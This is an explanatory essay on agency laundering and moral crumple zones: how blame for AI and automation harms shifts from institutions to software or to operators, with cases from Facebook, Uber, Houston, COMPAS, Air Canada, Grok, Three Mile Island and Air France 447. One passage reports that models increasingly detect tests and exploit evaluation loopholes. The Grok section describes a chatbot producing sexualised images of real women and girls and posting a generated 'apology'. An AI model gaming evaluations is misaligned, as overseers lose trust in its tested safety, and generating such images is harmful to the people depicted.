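# Agency laundering and moral crumple zones: how blame for AI harms moves away from institutions

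## Responsibility, blame and the parties to an AI harm

Agency laundering and the moral crumple zone are concepts in the ethics of technology that describe how blame for a harm can move away from the organisation that built or deployed an automated system. Both depend on older distinctions between kinds of responsibility, which an invented example can illustrate.

An insurance company pays disability benefits to a customer. Its software compares customers with payroll records, wrongly matches him to another man of the same name, and recommends stopping his payments on the grounds that he has gone back to work. A clerk sees the recommendation but not the payroll record, and clicks "approve". The next month the customer cannot pay his rent.

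Three accounts of this case are true. The software made a wrong match, the clerk approved a wrong decision, and the company stopped paying a man it owed money. A manager, journalist or judge who gives only one of these accounts has already partly decided who gets the blame.

### The captain and the storm

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), used a story about a sea captain to show that "responsible" has several meanings. The story is reprinted in Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk every night of his final voyage, and so was responsible for the loss of the ship. There were rumours that he was insane, but doctors considered him responsible for his actions. He always maintained that exceptional winter storms were responsible for the loss.

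Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a position. A ship's captain, for example, has to foresee bad weather and obstacles and plot a course around them. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham extend the idea to duties that every adult has, such as operating heavy machinery with care. A person has causal responsibility for an outcome when something he or she did is a key part of the explanation for it. If the captain gets drunk and wrecks the ship, no adequate explanation of the wreck could leave out the drinking. Capacity responsibility concerns the person's abilities and information. If the captain drank because of extreme clinical anxiety, he still caused the wreck but may have lacked the capacity to answer for it, though Rubel and colleagues add that this might not clear him completely.

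In his defence, the captain answered a moral charge with a causal claim about the storm. That claim may have been true, since storms can sink ships, but a storm has no duties and nobody can ask it for its reasons.

The insurance company's software is in much the same position as the storm. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that an AI system can cause things and have tasks, but cannot have moral duties, because it cannot choose to act differently. They write that the dominant view in philosophy is that AI systems are not moral agents, and that no legal system treats them as legal persons. The law does recognise companies as persons, and Porter and colleagues treat them as moral agents too, on the understanding that a company's agency is ultimately that of the people in it. That leaves the customer with two candidates for blame, the clerk and the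 company.

### Why causing a harm is not enough for blame

Porter and colleagues set a low bar for causal responsibility, since a party need only be *a* cause of the outcome. They suggest testing whether the party's action was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. The wrong match, the clerk's click, and the company's rule that a click stops payment at once are together enough to stop the money, but no two of them would be enough without the third. All three are therefore causes. The fact that a stranger shares the customer's name is also a cause, one step further back.

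A test that counts the stranger's name as a cause cannot settle who deserves blame. Johnson gives the example of a driver who fails to stop at a stop sign because she has a heart attack. Her failure causes an accident, but she may not be to blame for it.

Philosophers differ somewhat on what else blame requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most analyses share: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act differently. Johnson requires capacity, a causal link and a breach of duty. Rubel and colleagues combine role, causal and capacity responsibility, and count access to the relevant information as part of capacity. On all of these views, a person can be the last and most visible cause of a harm and still deserve no blame.

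The clerk's click helped cause the harm, and checking recommendations was her job. But her screen showed nothing she could check them against, and the company may have expected her to clear a case every thirty seconds. Porter and colleagues propose that a duty attached to a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The clerk's duty to check fails at least one of these conditions and probably two. The company chose the software, laid out the screen and set the pace, and it could have found out how often the matching goes wrong. If the screen had shown a payroll record with a different date of birth, and she had had ten minutes to read it, the clerk would be blameworthy as well.

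Her fault would not cancel the company's. Johnson illustrates blame with a night guard who forgets to check a bank's door and so lets in a burglar. The guard is at fault, but the guard's carelessness does not make the burglar less guilty. How much blame each party deserves depends on that party's own duties, knowledge and freedom, and several parties can each fully meet the conditions for blame. Porter and colleagues expect that an operator will often bear some, but not all, of the fault for an accident.

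### Blame, accountability and liability

To blame someone morally is to judge that he or she fell short of a duty or a standard of care. Accountability is being open to a justified demand to explain one's reasons and actions. Rubel and colleagues put this demand at the centre of moral responsibility: a responsible person should be able to explain what she did, and why, in terms that others can understand. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" more narrowly, for deserving blame or sanction.)

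In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues adopt the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that accountability is a relationship between an actor and a "forum", which can question the actor, judge the answers and possibly impose sanctions. The forum may include the people harmed, regulators, journalists or elected officials. An actor that did not do the damage may still be accountable because of its money, its place in a hierarchy or its ability to explain what happened. When the customer asks why his payments stopped, the clerk can tell him only that the recommendation appeared on the screen. The company can investigate the match, and it owes him an explanation even before anyone has established fault.

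Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for a harm. Porter and colleagues explain that in common-law countries a crime generally requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. Negligence, the main route to compensation, requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. Other rules make a party pay even if it was not at fault. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's wrong. In Rubel and colleagues' retelling of Hart's story, a court convicts the captain, who had been drinking, of criminal negligence, and his employer bears the financial liability.

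An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also titled *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, notes that people often conflate responsibility with liability. If one defendant pays more of a victim's compensation, another can pay less. Anyone who thinks of blame in the same way will wrongly assume that blaming the clerk more means blaming the company less.

### Who controls what

The benefits software could be decades old, but the harms that now worry governments come from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI more broadly, including leading models in specialised domains and the agents and robots that others build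 on top of them.

An AI agent is a system that takes many steps with tools, such as running code or sending messages, with little human direction. Definitions vary on how little: *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* refers to "relatively little human intervention during execution", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) to "little to no human oversight". Intervention and oversight differ, since a person can watch an agent closely and never step in. A human in the loop is a person who must review or approve what an automated system does, before or while it acts. The clerk is a human in the loop, but the term describes only her position in the process, not whether she can understand the system or change what it does.

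Suppose that the insurance company replaces its old software with an agent built on a frontier model. The parties to a wrong decision would then include at least these:

| Party | What it typically controls | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training, its built-in safeguards, testing before release, terms of use | The firm that trained the model |
| Deployer | Whether to use the system and for what, which records and tools it can reach, staffing, appeals | The insurance company |
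| Operator | A particular run: starting it, watching it, approving or stopping its actions | The clerk |
| User | The requests and information that go in | The customer, if he files claims through the agent |
| Outside evaluator | Which tests to run within the access it has, and what to report | A firm hired to test the model or the agent |

One organization can hold several of these roles. An AI company that runs its own agents on its own computers is both developer and deployer, and its staff are the operators. A party can also lose control, as when a developer publishes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and then has little say over who deploys it.

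The evaluator is in an unusual position because it may know a good deal about a danger but have no power to stop a release. It may also miss dangers. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. An evaluator would have a fair excuse if it missed such a capability after careful work, but not if it ignored signs of it.

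### Four barriers to accountability

With so many parties involved, a harm can easily end with nobody answering for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave the standard explanation in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), which identified four barriers to accountability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restated them for machine learning, in which a system derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

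**Many hands.** Teams build software from modules that other teams or companies wrote, and run it on hardware that can also fail. The most visible cause of an accident may therefore be far removed from the decisions that led to it. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. The investigators Leveson and Turner found it hard to blame any single person.

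Machine learning divides the work among more groups. One frames the problem and picks the data, another trains the model, and another monitors it in use. Many products also start from a general-purpose model that a large company trained and a smaller one adapted to a specific job. If that model does harm in the new setting, the smaller company may have misused it, or the larger one may have failed to state what it was fit for. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical challenge, which weakens any claim that a system's complexity makes responsibility impossible to find. When AI agents delegate work to other agents, there are more steps to trace.

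Nissenbaum used "bug" for errors of modelling, design and coding alike. Programmers spoke of bugs as natural hazards, which implied that nobody was at fault for them. The excuse is partly true, since no large program is free of errors. But as debugging tools improve, leaving in a bug that was once unavoidable becomes negligent. Machine learning has again widened the range of errors that count as unavoidable, because a statistical model will always get some cases wrong.

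Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer for a harm to blaming the bullet in a shooting. It seems natural to blame the computer as one would have blamed a person, because computers took over tasks that people in responsible positions used to do. She also saw that once people have one explanation for an injury, they tend to underestimate the part that others played.

Cooper and colleagues show how this barrier and the previous one can work together. In their example, engineers build a model to detect tumours and promise 94 per cent accuracy. When it misses a patient's cancer, they can reply that the model is performing as expected, which ignores that someone decided to accept that error rate. If the patient rejects that answer, the engineers can call the individual mistake a bug.

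**Ownership without liability.** Software companies claimed strong property rights in their products while disclaiming liability for them in licence terms. Cooper and colleagues find that this practice has persisted, and that some firms now cite trade secrets to refuse independent audits. They also describe a variation on blaming the computer, in which the manufacturer blames the human user. They give the example of accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot driving feature, where a claim that the driver misused the system can obscure the company's responsibility for an unclear or misleading interface.

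None of the four barriers is inherent to software. Cooper and colleagues point out that many researchers set about correcting discriminatory models when they could have excused them as buggy or statistically inevitable. The barriers persist where institutions tolerate them, and institutions often have reason to, because answering for a harm is expensive.

An institution can avoid answering for an AI harm through agency laundering or a moral crumple zone. Rubel and colleagues define agency laundering as a party obscuring its responsibility for a result by having a system or process bring it about, so that others cannot demand an account. Elish (2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

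## How an institution credits its decisions to an automated system

If the customer in the benefits case complained, the insurance company could reply that its software had matched him to a payroll record. That would be accurate but would leave out everything the company itself had decided. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) analyse what is wrong with such replies in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, expanding their 2019 article. They took the name "agency laundering" from money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with the takings of a lawful business so that nobody can tell where it came from. In agency laundering, an institution mixes its own decision with the workings of some other process.

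### The department chair

Their main example, which involves no computer, is a university department chair who has the power to set the curriculum. She wants to abolish phlogiston studies (the study of a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things) without a quarrel with the colleagues who teach it. So she hands the decision to a committee of people she knows want the subject gone. When the phlogiston scholars complain, she replies that the committee made the decision.

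Rubel and colleagues draw five conditions from this story. A person or institution launders its agency when all of them hold:

1. It is morally responsible for some domain. The chair is in charge of the curriculum.
2. It ensures that some process, person or other body has a causal role in that domain. The chair appoints the committee, and the curriculum would not change without the committee's work.
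3. It ascribes morally relevant qualities to what that body does, such as neutrality or reliability, either openly or by implication. Appointing a committee implies that its members will weigh the evidence fairly and might surprise the chair.
4. It thereby obscures how far it caused the result itself. The committee seems to have made the decision, though the chair settled the outcome when she picked the members.
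5. As a result, it fails to account adequately for something for which it is morally responsible. The chair can explain why she formed a committee, but nobody hears why she wanted the subject gone.

Without the fifth condition, the definition would also cover honest delegation. Suppose a different chair thinks phlogiston studies should go, and knows the subject has so little support that any committee would vote against it. She appoints a committee anyway, because she believes departments should govern themselves democratically. She too is in charge of the curriculum, gives a committee a causal role and presents it as fair, and the committee may obscure her part in raising the matter. But she only has to explain why she appointed a committee, and she can give her real reasons. The first chair cannot, because her real reason was to get the result she wanted without defending it.

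The first chair deceived her colleagues about how the department reached its decision. Rubel and colleagues think she also did something worse. Abolishing the subject may have been the right choice, and she may even have been doing her job well. But her colleagues were entitled to ask for her reasons, and she arranged matters so that they would not know to ask. If she had lied about her reasons, they could at least have pressed her on the lie. Rubel and colleagues likewise do not count merely blaming a computer as laundering, because they regard it as a straightforward denial of responsibility that others can see and dispute.

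An institution can launder its agency without a machine, for example through a committee. In a 2019 article, Rubel and colleagues asked whether David Cameron had laundered his agency through the Brexit referendum, and left readers to decide. An institution can also launder its agency through a person who approves a system's outputs. Tech Policy Press' *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* points out that an institution can blame the operator in one case and claim in the next that the system acted alone, depending on which account suits it.

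### Facebook, Uber, Houston and Loomis

In 2017 reporters at the news organisation ProPublica used Facebook's automated system to buy an advertisement aimed at antisemites. The system offered them a category called "Jew hater", with more than 2,200 members. That audience was too small for an effective campaign, so the system suggested adding other categories, such as "Second Amendment". Facebook approved the advertisement with minor changes. The company later explained that algorithms had created the categories from users' answers to profile questions about subjects such as education and hobbies.

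Rubel and colleagues call this a clear case of laundering. Facebook controlled the platform and chose to let software create and suggest the categories. By selling them to advertisers without human review, which also saved labour costs, it implied they were relevant and appropriate. Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, responded that Facebook "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way". Rubel and colleagues accept that this was true but consider it inadequate. They hold that Facebook owed people its reasons for building an advertising system that ran with so little supervision, and that it pointed to the algorithm instead.

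They also answer two possible defences. The first is that users typed in the slurs. Those users did wrong, but we can infer little from that about what Facebook was responsible for. The second is that Facebook promised to fix the problem, but the promise shows that the problem was within its control. Still, they quote only one sentence of Sandberg's statement, so a reader cannot tell whether she went on to accept the fault, which matters to the charge.

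The ride-hailing company Uber uses its app to remind drivers of their own goals, for example by telling a driver that she is close to earning $50 for the shift. The app also offers drivers their next passenger before the current ride is over. Critics call both practices manipulative, but Rubel and colleagues do not think either is agency laundering, because Uber does not hide what it is doing. A spokesperson told the *New York Times* that the company used these methods as incentives to drive. However, Rubel and colleagues add that if the app were so much like a game that drivers became addicted, Uber would be causing far more of their driving than it appeared to, and an adequate account would have to include that.

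Uber also tells drivers when it expects "surge pricing", the higher fares it charges when passengers outnumber drivers. A message might say that a surge is likely on New Year's Eve, but it does not guarantee one, and drivers do not know when they accept a ride whether they will get the higher fare. If enough drivers respond to the message, supply catches up with demand and the surge disappears, so a driver who went to Times Square because of the prediction earns the normal rate.

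Rubel and colleagues think the surge messages are laundering because Uber presents the surge as a fact about the outside world. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." But Uber defines what a surge is, designs the payment system and sends the messages. Their argument about the messages is persuasive, but their evidence for what Uber told disappointed drivers is thin. Kalanick's remark is the only company statement they quote about this, and he was talking about surge pricing in general.

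Their next case is the Houston Independent School District, which set out in 2012 to improve teaching by firing its least effective teachers. It identified them with EVAAS, a proprietary program from SAS that uses pupils' annual test results to estimate each teacher's contribution to their progress. According to Rubel and colleagues, the district "exited" between 20 and 25 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective in the first three years. The teachers sued, and by the same account a federal court agreed in 2017 that the district had violated their right to due process.

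Teachers could not check their scores because the program was proprietary, and the district had no procedure for finding clerical or coding errors. It also would not have corrected an error if one had been found. The district explained in a published FAQ that changing one teacher's data would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's score.

The district argued that EVAAS reliably measured student progress. Even if it did, progress has many causes besides the teacher. The American Statistical Association stated in 2014 that most studies find that teachers have only a marginal effect on the test scores such programs use, and that rankings of teachers are unstable even under the best conditions. The district had told teachers that it was firing them for being ineffective, which it could not have known. By repeating that the program measured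 progress well, the district drew attention away from its own decision to fire people over results that they largely did not control. Rubel and colleagues conclude that this was agency laundering, and worse than secrecy, because the district gave the wrong reasons to teachers who asked for an explanation.

Their last case looks at first like the most obvious example of agency laundering. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to crimes connected with a drive-by shooting. The court ordered a report on him that included scores from COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. COMPAS classed him as high risk. The judge referred to the scores and gave him a sentence in the maximum range, although its developer, Northpointe, had made clear that it did not design COMPAS for sentencing.

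But the judge also cited conduct that Loomis had admitted and Loomis's behaviour during earlier supervision, and said that these led him to a similar conclusion. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court found no error in the sentence, because independent factors supported it. The court also prohibited judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required reports that include them to carry warnings. Rubel and colleagues hold that this was not laundering, because a Wisconsin judge has to give his or her own reasons and cannot use the program to avoid responsibility for the decision. If the judge had deliberated just as carefully but written only that he agreed with COMPAS, they would have called it laundering.

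This verdict holds only if the judge's stated reasons were his real ones. Rubel and colleagues admit that the score may have guided him and that he may have found his reasons afterwards. In that case the court would have claimed as its own a decision that a program had shaped, which is the opposite of laundering. Loomis would still have received a false account, and the supreme court's rule could not have prevented it, since any judge can add a paragraph of independent reasons.

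### The responsibility gap

An institution accused of laundering might argue that nobody was responsible in the first place. The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave this argument its standard form in 2004, under the name "responsibility gap". In his view, people can fairly answer for a machine only if they have enough control over what it does. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, so neither its builders nor its owners can predict its behaviour. Matthias argued that if it does harm, it may be a mistake to hold any of them responsible.

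On the dominant view in philosophy, a machine is not a moral agent, so it cannot bear responsibility in people's place. IBM made a similar argument in a 1979 company presentation. One slide, reproduced in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), stated that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision.

Matthias's examples include a lift that learns from patterns of use and strands an executive who is late for a meeting, a diagnostic system that wrongly tells many people they have lung cancer, and a toy that knocks over a child while learning its way around a new home. Rubel and colleagues reply that we should also consider what the toy's manufacturer did. Suppose the company sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock a toddler over. It chose to make something heavy, mobile and unpredictable, and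 by selling it as a toy, it implied that it was safe for children. If the company then says machine learning is opaque and it could not have anticipated the injury, it obscures those choices. They argue that claiming a responsibility gap can itself be a way to launder agency. They also describe a "preemptive" form, in which someone sets up a system specifically to avoid answering for its results.

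In their example, though, the company had skimped on testing. The case for real gaps in responsibility is much stronger if nobody did anything wrong. A manufacturer might test the toy in hundreds of homes, limit its weight and speed, and warn parents that it would go on learning. The toy might still hurt a child through a habit it picked up from the layout of one living room, which no reasonable test would have revealed. Under Rubel and colleagues' own test of capacity, a party is responsible only for what it could have found out under reasonable conditions, so the manufacturer is not responsible for the injury. The parents are not responsible either, and the toy cannot be.

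A babysitter who knocks over a child can be at fault. Replacing the babysitter with a learning machine removes someone who could have been to blame without making anybody else more blameworthy. An injury caused by the machine differs from an ordinary accident, such as a falling branch, because a person used to do the machine's job. If companies and governments hand over enough of these jobs, there will be many more injuries for which nobody deserves blame, even if everyone involved takes care.

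The best reply is that somebody still decided to put an unpredictable machine among children. Rubel and colleagues cite Mark Coeckelbergh and Ger Wackers's view that organisations running complex and vulnerable systems must try to imagine what might go wrong, beyond what the law requires. By that reasoning, the manufacturer has something to explain but does not necessarily deserve blame, since a good explanation might satisfy everyone. So there can be a gap in blame without a gap in accountability. A manufacturer that publishes its tests and argues that no one could have foreseen the injury may be describing a real gap, but one that says only that the algorithm is a black box is using the idea of a gap to avoid questions.

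Rubel and colleagues leave open whether any gaps are real, but they allow that an institution may create one for good reasons. For example, an agency might replace arbitrary human assessments of defendants with a program like COMPAS and openly acknowledge the program's biases. Like the democratic chair, the agency has to justify its decision to use the program, and it has not hidden that decision.

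### Bias laundering and masking

At a conference in 2016, the programmer and writer Maciej Cegłowski described machine learning as "like money laundering for bias". If police have patrolled Black neighbourhoods more heavily than others, their records will show more crime there. A program that learns from those records will send more police to the same places, and its mathematics will look neutral to anyone who does not examine the data.

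The scale of automated decisions adds to the problem. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, distinguish "retail bias", which comes from individual human decisions, from "wholesale bias", which comes from applying one automated procedure to many people. They warn that the procedure's apparent objectivity makes it easier to deny discriminatory results or explain them away.

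An institution can launder its agency by using a program to avoid answering for any kind of wrong, not only bias. A school district could do this with a scoring program that was equally inaccurate for every ethnic group. Cegłowski's remark is about how a calculation can hide prejudice, whereas Rubel and colleagues ask who no longer has to give reasons.

The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst use "masking" for something narrower, the deliberate use of data mining to hide an intention to discriminate. Suppose a landlord who wants to exclude Black tenants picks a screening program because he knows it scores applicants by postcode. He is masking, and if he then tells rejected applicants that an impartial system assessed them, he is probably laundering his agency as well. A landlord who buys the same program with no intention to discriminate is not masking, but he may still be laundering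 his agency if he gives applicants the same answer and refuses to explain why he relies on the program.

### Problems with the definition

The definition starts from a moral responsibility, and people often disagree about whether an institution has one. Someone who thinks Facebook should be a neutral conduit for its users will deny that it had any duty to keep racists from finding an audience. Rubel and colleagues respond that the case concerns paid advertising, not conversation between users, and that Facebook already judged content and restricted some advertisements. They add that laundering requires only a general responsibility for the domain, not a breach of a more specific duty.

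This helps less than they suggest. The fifth condition concerns a failure to account for events for which the institution is morally responsible, so the dispute about what it was responsible for remains. Critics can avoid most of the difficulty by claiming only that a company should explain how its product works and why it sells it. Even people who want platforms to be neutral can agree with that.

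The condition about ascribing qualities has the opposite problem, since almost everyone who uses software meets it. Facebook implied that its categories were relevant by offering them for sale. By that standard, a shop that uses a calculator implies that the calculator is reliable. Rubel and colleagues find the condition satisfied in all their cases, including those they conclude are not laundering. It therefore doesn't help tell which of their cases are laundering, although it is supposed to help distinguish laundering from simply blaming the computer.

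They do not discuss this objection. A stricter version of the condition might require that the quality ascribed to the process make the result look independent of the institution. The chair's committee would meet this condition, because its apparent neutrality concealed her choice. So would Uber's surge forecasts, which looked like reports on the market. It would be harder to show that Facebook's advertising categories meet it, because a category's relevance to advertisers does not suggest that Facebook played no part in producing it.

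Rubel and colleagues also leave open whether laundering has to be intentional. They think their definition allows inadvertent laundering, but say its moral importance needs more thought. Their example of the two chairs seems to suggest that laundering does have to be intentional, because the chairs differ mainly in motive. Motive probably matters because it determines what a person has to explain. The first chair rigged a vote, so she would have to include the rigging in an honest account.

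An institution can fail to give an adequate account without any such scheme. Officials in Houston may have sincerely believed that EVAAS measured good teaching. Even then, the teachers would have lost their jobs for a reason that was probably false, with no way to challenge it. The officials would be less blameworthy, at least until somebody showed them the statisticians' warnings. If they kept giving the same explanation after that, it would be hard to call the laundering inadvertent.

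Whether disclosure defeats a charge of agency laundering depends on what the institution discloses. Uber was open about its goal reminders, and that was enough to clear it. Houston was also open in a sense, because everyone knew that it used EVAAS and it published its reasons for refusing to correct individual scores. But it did not give a truthful reason for firing particular people.

The insurance company might likewise tell its customer that "an automated system assisted in this decision". This discloses the use of software but not the company's choices. To explain the decision adequately, the company would have to say what few companies would want to tell a customer: that it stops payments based on a matching name, that it does not compare dates of birth, and why it considers this acceptable.

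Another objection is that "laundering" is just a metaphor. In 2019 Rubel and colleagues denied that it was a metaphor, or at least any more of one than "money laundering" is. By 2021 they accepted that it was, but argued that it was useful because it helps people grasp the problem before they have followed the whole argument. The better defence of the concept is that it explains differences between similar cases, such as Uber's two kinds of message.

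### Air Canada's chatbot

Commentators often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case in the Civil Resolution Tribunal, as one in which a company tried to blame its chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The website's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date of the ticket. The answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets there and back for a total of about $1,640, applied for the discount within days, and did not get it.

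In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not pay the refund. Before the tribunal, it argued that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that Air Canada was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

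The claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity is therefore Rivers's paraphrase. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) correctly describes it as the tribunal's interpretation of Air Canada's argument. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, presents it as what Air Canada argued. The argument that Rivers recorded was broader in one way, since it would also have freed the airline from liability for its human staff. He noted that Air Canada did not explain the basis for it.

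Several of the conditions for laundering hold. Air Canada was responsible for what it told customers, gave a chatbot the job of telling them, and implied that the answers were reliable by putting the chatbot on its website. It did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was. But the airline did not hide its control over the chatbot, which it had already told Moffatt it would correct. Its defence looks more like the plain denial of responsibility that Rubel and colleagues distinguish from laundering. The denial was easy to see and dispute, and the tribunal rejected it.

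Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website, which would have shifted the fault to the customer. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

### Grok's "apology"

In the second chatbot case, the company hardly had to say anything. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter real photographs of women and children to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that, according to separate estimates by the *New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Grok had made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

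One image, from 28 December, showed two young girls. Grok's account on X later posted a message of "deep regret" about it, which cited a failure in safeguards and said xAI was reviewing the matter. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported that Grok had generated the message at a user's request. xAI had not posted it and had been silent for days.

Many newsrooms nevertheless reported the message as an apology. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* collected examples, including a Reuters headline that began "Grok says" and a Newsweek headline in which Grok "apologizes". A report in the Arizona Daily Star said that xAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, then said that its chatbot had posted an apology.

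The same account had also posted a message taking the opposite attitude, which Orland (2026), in *No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images*, quoted as dismissing the images as "just pixels" and suggesting that people who could not handle innovation should log off. Neither message was evidence of what anyone at xAI thought. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) criticised newsrooms for treating generated text as a corporate admission.

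The case does not fit the five conditions neatly. xAI was responsible for its product, which made the images. But it was mostly journalists who credited Grok with the capacity for regret. The definition requires an institution to obscure its own role, so it does not cover a company that benefits when others do so.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) offers a concept that fits better, the "ethics sink", which is a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they mistake a system for a moral agent. The paper is about government offices, but its claim that design choices are themselves moral acts when they make this mistake more likely also applies to xAI. People at a company chose to give Grok a named account on a social network and have it publish text in the first person. They could have labeled its messages or stopped it from describing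 what xAI was doing.

Air Canada had to answer Moffatt's claim because a tribunal could order it to pay. Newspaper readers had no such power over xAI, and those who believed Grok had apologised had less reason to ask why the company had not apologised.

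## How blame settles on the nearest human operator

An institution that launders its agency points to a machine, but blame for an automated system's failure can also fall on the person closest to it. The anthropologist Elish first posted her paper on these "moral crumple zones" in April 2016 and published the final version in 2019. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

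Elish developed the idea from two well-known accidents. She examines the gap between what the operators could control and what the public believed they could control, and does not claim new findings about the accidents' causes.

### Three Mile Island

Part of the reactor core in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania melted on 28 March 1979, three months after the unit entered commercial service. In this kind of reactor, water in one set of pipes carries heat from the core to a second set, where water turns to steam and drives a turbine. If the water stops circulating, the core overheats.

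At four in the morning, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow in the second set. The plant's automatic controls worked well at first, shutting down the reactor and starting backup pumps within seconds. But a relief valve that had opened to release pressure stuck open, and cooling water drained away. Water from the backup pumps could not get through because workers had left valves closed after a routine test two days before.

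The operators in the control room could tell from the alarms that something was badly wrong, but not what. No indicator showed them the position of the closed valves. They had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that too much water was flowing and switched off the pumps that the automatic controls had started. The core went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of it melted.

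Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". In May, an Associated Press report was headlined "Human Error Cited in 3-Mile Accident". Its first paragraph mentioned that the operators "could not tell what was happening in the reactor", but readers had to reach the end to learn that control rooms were often badly designed.

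Other people had made decisions that mattered at least as much. The clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. The presidential commission that investigated the accident described problems like these as systemic and called for more attention to how people and control systems work together. Yet the commission also wrote, in the opening pages of its report, that the equipment was so good that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

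That sentence may well be true, but the accident would also have been minor if the relief valve had closed. To single out the operators' mistake from the other necessary causes, the commission needed a further reason, such as that the operators should have known better. However, their instruments suggested the opposite of what was happening.

Elish's evidence about public opinion is fairly thin. She quotes two headlines, a passage from the commission's report and a remark from a 1999 television documentary, and she does not count how often the press blamed anyone else. Her examples show that prominent accounts blamed the operators, but not how much the public as a whole blamed them.

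### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The A330 is "fly-by-wire", meaning that the pilot's stick sends instructions to computers, which control the aircraft. In normal operation, the computers override any instruction that would cause a stall, a loss of lift when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

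Ice crystals blocked the aircraft's Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure its speed. The autopilot could not work without a reliable speed reading, so it handed control to the pilots and sounded an alarm. The computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

One of the two junior pilots pulled back on his stick and raised the nose, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The wings should have met the air at an angle of about 3 degrees, and a stall begins at about 10. The angle reached 23 degrees in little more than a minute. The design of the controls gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back.

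The angle later reached 41 degrees. The computer rejected this reading as invalid, and the spoken stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

The French investigators concluded that the frozen tubes had started the chain of events and that the crew's responses had led to the crash. They also listed training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems among the causes. CNN's headline in July 2012 was "Final Air France crash report says pilots failed to react swiftly". CNN reported only in the second half of the story that Airbus knew the tubes on A330s could ice up and had begun to replace them. This aircraft still had the old ones.

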